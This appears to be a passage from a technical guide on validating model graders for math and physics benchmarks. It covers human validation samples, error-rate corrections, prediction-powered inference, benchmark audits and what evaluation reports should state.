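Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, so a team that relies on model grading also needs a validation sample marked by humans. The team can use this sample to estimate the grader's errors, correct a benchmark score and work out how uncertain the result is.

### Drawing a validation sample

The safest sample is drawn at random from the solutions that the model will grade. It should cover every solver and topic that the team wants to report on, because a grader's error rates can differ between them. It also needs enough solutions that human markers fail, because the leniency rate is estimated from these alone. If the true leniency rate is 20%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 human-failed solutions. If human markers pass two-thirds of the solutions in a benchmark, they would need to mark about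 180 to find that many.

A random sample may contain too few solutions at some score levels. The team can instead draw a fixed number from each level of the model's scores, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose a grader passes 800 of 1,000 solutions and fails 200, and humans mark 100 from each group. The humans fail 20 of the 100 that the grader passed, and pass 10 of the 100 that it failed. Each solution from the first group stands for eight, and each one from the second stands for two, so the grader made an estimated 160 wrong passes and 180 correct fails. It therefore passed about 160 of the 340 solutions that humans would fail, a leniency rate of 47%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20/110, or 18%.

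Two people should mark each solution independently, with a third to settle disagreements, as in *QEDBENCH*. Otherwise, human mistakes count as the grader's. Suppose 30% of proofs are correct and human markers get 5% of their verdicts wrong, roughly the rate estimated earlier for the Open Proof Corpus. A perfect grader would appear to have a harshness rate of 11%, because about one in nine of the proofs that humans passed would be wrong. The second examiner's check in the Indian physics exams catches some mistakes but doesn't show how much two people marking independently would differ. Pathak and colleagues suggest independently re-marking a representative subset as a next step.

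The number of problems matters too, because solutions to the same problem aren't independent. Grayzel's 200 validation proofs came from only 30 problems. If errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.2, those proofs would carry about as much information as 94 independent ones, while 200 proofs from 100 problems would carry about as much as 167.

Grayzel allowed for this by resampling whole problems. A program draws 30 problems at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, keeps all the solutions to each, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. If two solvers attempted the same problems, each draw should keep both solvers' solutions to a problem together.

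### Correcting a pass rate

The earlier formula for a solver's measured pass rate, here called q, uses its true pass rate p and the grader's harshness rate h and leniency rate l:

q = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)l.

Collecting the terms in p gives q − l = p(1 − h − l), so

p = (q − l) / (1 − h − l).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. For DeepSeek-V3 in *QEDBENCH*, q is 72.2%, l is 39.6% and h is 12.3%, so

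p = (0.722 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.123 − 0.396) = 0.326 / 0.481 = 67.8%.

This almost exactly matches the experts' 67.7%, as it should when the error rates come from the same proofs.

The correction also makes the result less precise. Dividing by 0.481 roughly doubles the sampling error in q. With 1,360 independent proofs, q has a standard error of 1.2 points, which becomes 2.5 points after the correction. Errors in l and h add more. If n is the number of solutions that only the model graded, and humans failed m₀ of the validation solutions and passed m₁, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

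[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × l(1 − l)/m₀ + p² × h(1 − h)/m₁] / (1 − h − l)².

With 65 human-failed and 135 human-passed solutions, the standard error rises to 6.2 points, which makes the 95% interval about 24 points wide.

The pass rate among those 200 human marks would have a standard error of only 3.3 points, so the team would do better to ignore the model's grades. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human marks alone. If the two error rates are equal and the model can grade unlimited solutions, both rates must be below about 15%, and the limit is lower when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on a set of chatbot comparisons met the condition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with error rates of 10% and 19% on IMO-GradingBench, would only just meet it.

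### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human marks and also works with partial credit. The team takes the model's average mark and subtracts its average error on the validation sample. Suppose the model gives 1,000 solutions an average of 4.1 out of 7. On a separate random validation sample of 100, the model averages 4.2 and the human graders average 3.3. The model's marks on the sample are 0.9 too high on average, so the estimate for the 1,000 solutions is 4.1 − 0.9 = 3.2.

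Another way to get this result is to start from the human average of 3.3 and lower it by 0.1, because the model scored the validation sample slightly higher than the rest. A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies that adjustment by a number λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (model's mean on the other solutions − model's mean on the validation sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model's marks. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a poor grader does little harm to it.

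The benefit depends on how closely the model's marks follow the human ones. Suppose both sets of marks have a variance of 7. If the differences between them have a variance of 1.5, the original method gives a standard error of 0.15 marks, compared with 0.26 for the 100 human marks alone. Reaching that precision with human marks alone would take about 320 of them. If the differences have a variance of 4, about the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Trojan-Bench, the method improves precision only as much as about 50 extra human marks would.

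*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the correction formula when the samples are large and the validation sample is random. The next table applies the published formulas to the DeepSeek-V3 example, with 1,360 proofs graded only by the model and 200 also graded by humans.

| Estimate of the pass rate | Standard error |
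|---|---|
| Model's pass rate, uncorrected | 1.2 points, plus a bias of 4.5 points |
| Correction formula | 6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 points |
| Human marks alone | 3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9 points |

PPI++ does best, but it improves on human marks alone only as much as about 55 more human marks would. The uncorrected pass rate would typically be closer to the truth than the correction formula's output, because DeepSeek-V3's wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel. A team can't know this without human marks.

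A single λ may be too crude for partial credit. For example, a grader that can only give 0, 1, 6 or 7 might give 6 to work that humans score 4 on average. Chen and colleagues describe a more efficient method that first estimates the average human mark for each mark the model gives. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a method that also narrows the intervals, by dividing the solutions into groups and choosing how many to mark by hand in each. The gains can be modest. On one set of tasks, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports intervals 85% as wide as those from human marks alone. Getting the same width from human marks alone would take about 38% more of them.

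Lee and colleagues also extended the correction formula to several score levels, using a table that shows, for each mark a solution can deserve, how often the model gives each of the other marks. For marks from 0 to 7, that table has 56 rates, too many to estimate from a small validation sample unless some levels are merged.

### Can a team reuse the grader's error rates?

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error is the same on the validation sample as on the remaining solutions. This assumption fails if the team deliberately balances good and bad work in the sample. With DeepSeek-V3's error rates, an evenly split sample would show an average bias of about 14 points, and subtracting this from 72.2% would give about 59%. The correction formula would still return 67.8%, because it needs only l and h to stay the same. Lee and colleagues give this as their main argument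 for the formula. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates a grader's error rates from labelled data, but uses them in a statistical test on the large unlabelled set.

However, the error rates l and h may differ between solvers. If 30% of a solver's proofs are bad and the grader passes 50% of those instead of 39.6%, the solver's measured pass rate rises by about 3 points. Correcting it with the old error rates then gives a pass rate that is 6.5 points too high.

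*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both solvers' scores with the same error rates widened this false deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). A shared correction can't change which solver is ahead, because it only divides the measured gap by 1 − h − l (Youden's J). PPI++ with separate human marks for each solver correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true lead of 4.8.

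J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a gap that would have been a warning. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each solver, along with the difference and its confidence interval. But a shared correction can be wrong even when the values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

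An impossible corrected rate is another warning. If DeepSeek-V3 passed 35% of a weak solver's proofs, the formula would give a corrected rate of −10%. Unless that result was due to chance, the grader's leniency rate on those proofs must be below the 39.6% used in the formula, perhaps because a weak solver's mistakes are easier to spot.

### When the solver isn't at fault

All these methods adjust the model's scores to match human marks. They don't help if the humans and the model both rely on a wrong reference solution, or if the question has no single answer. Ansari and colleagues' September 2026 audit of six physics benchmarks separated such faults from solver errors.

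The reviewers first decided whether the question was well posed and the reference answer correct. If not, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise, they compared the solver's final answer with the reference, allowing for equivalent forms and conventions. They recorded a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct answer, and a solver error if the answer was incorrect. All six benchmarks require a final answer, so the audit provides little evidence about grading derivations.

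| Benchmark | Audited errors | Flawed question or reference | Grader error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The rule-based checkers in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics rejected many correct answers. HLE-Physics, the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, uses a model to compare answers, and most of the faults there were in the questions and reference answers. One question asked for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between stars. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol had correctly answered 2 − √2.

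GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after researchers audited the benchmark and removed 86 flawed questions from the original 202, leaving 116. The model earned the equivalent of 95.5 correct answers before the audit and 91.2 after it, so the score rose because there were fewer questions, not because the new procedure accepted more answers. If experts had repaired the 86 questions instead, the score on all 202 could have been anywhere from 45% to 88%, depending on how many of them the model solved.

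The choice of questions also favours GPT-5.6-Sol. The reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed in a separate run, so any flawed questions on which it matched the reference stayed in. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from about a quarter of a point to 3 points, and this selection may explain some of that growth.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, provides cleaner evidence. Experts reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer, repaired 29 and removed one. Using the same model grader before and after these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or from about 31 correct answers to about 43. Repairs often added a missing assumption. For example, the energy of a magnetic system in one CritPt question could differ by a factor of four depending on how the reader defined the spins, so the expert added the definition.

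Reviewers often disagreed about the cause of an error. On the first four benchmarks in the table, two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected questions and chose the same label for 71% of them. A third review settled the rest. For HLE-Physics, the first two reviewers disagreed 13 times about whether the benchmark or the solver was at fault, more than the 8 errors finally attributed to the solver. They had seen a preliminary review written by an AI model, which could have influenced them.

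### Which gradings need a human?

A model's confidence ratings can help examiners decide what to check first. In the second round of the Indian exam study, GPT-5.5 rated its confidence in each mark as high, medium or low and could flag a mark for human review. The table shows the model's average error as a percentage of the available marks.

| Exam | High confidence | Medium or low confidence |
|---|---|---|
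| National theory exam | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Selection camp, theory | 5.3% | 27.1% |
| Selection camp, experiments | 6.9% | 25.6% |
| University quantum exam | 9.8% | 28.2% |

Marks with lower confidence or a review flag were more likely to be far from the official score, but many large errors had high confidence and no flag. At the selection camp, accepting every high-confidence mark without a review flag would have left examiners only 174 of the 1,898 question parts to check. Of the 1,724 accepted marks, 87 were more than one mark away from the official score. The published percentages imply roughly 147 errors of that size in total, so checking the remaining 9% of parts would have caught about 40% of them, compared with about 9% if the same number of parts had been chosen at random.

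Pathak and colleagues conclude that examiners should use confidence labels only to decide what to inspect first. Examiners should also check a random sample of the remaining marks to estimate how many errors are left. In this case, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 errors of more than one mark. Scripts near a pass mark or selection cutoff need human marking whatever the confidence label, because a small error can change the outcome.

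### What should a report state?

Another team should be able to repeat the grading and judge how far to trust it. For that, a report needs to state:

- the exact version of the grader, the date and, for an open-weight model, the company that ran it;
- the full prompt, including any reference solution or marking scheme, and the score scale and pass mark;
- the reasoning effort setting, the output limit and the treatment of replies without a score;
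- the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the spread between them;
- the size and design of the validation sample, the number of problems in it and how well independent human markers agreed;
- the grader's agreement with the human marks, and its leniency and harshness rates for each solver, with confidence intervals;
- whether the published score is raw or corrected, the method of correction and the sources of uncertainty that its interval covers.

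The same open-weight model may behave differently depending on which company runs it. Grayzel's calls to the cheap models went to a changing pool of providers, which may explain part of the variation of about 2 points between runs of the same grader. Grayzel advises using one provider throughout and recording which provider answered each call.

Under Fiedler's checklist, authors should also make a weaker claim when J is low or differs between solvers, rather than pick the most favourable estimate. If the corrected gap between two solvers is 3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10, they should report that the grading doesn't show which solver is better.
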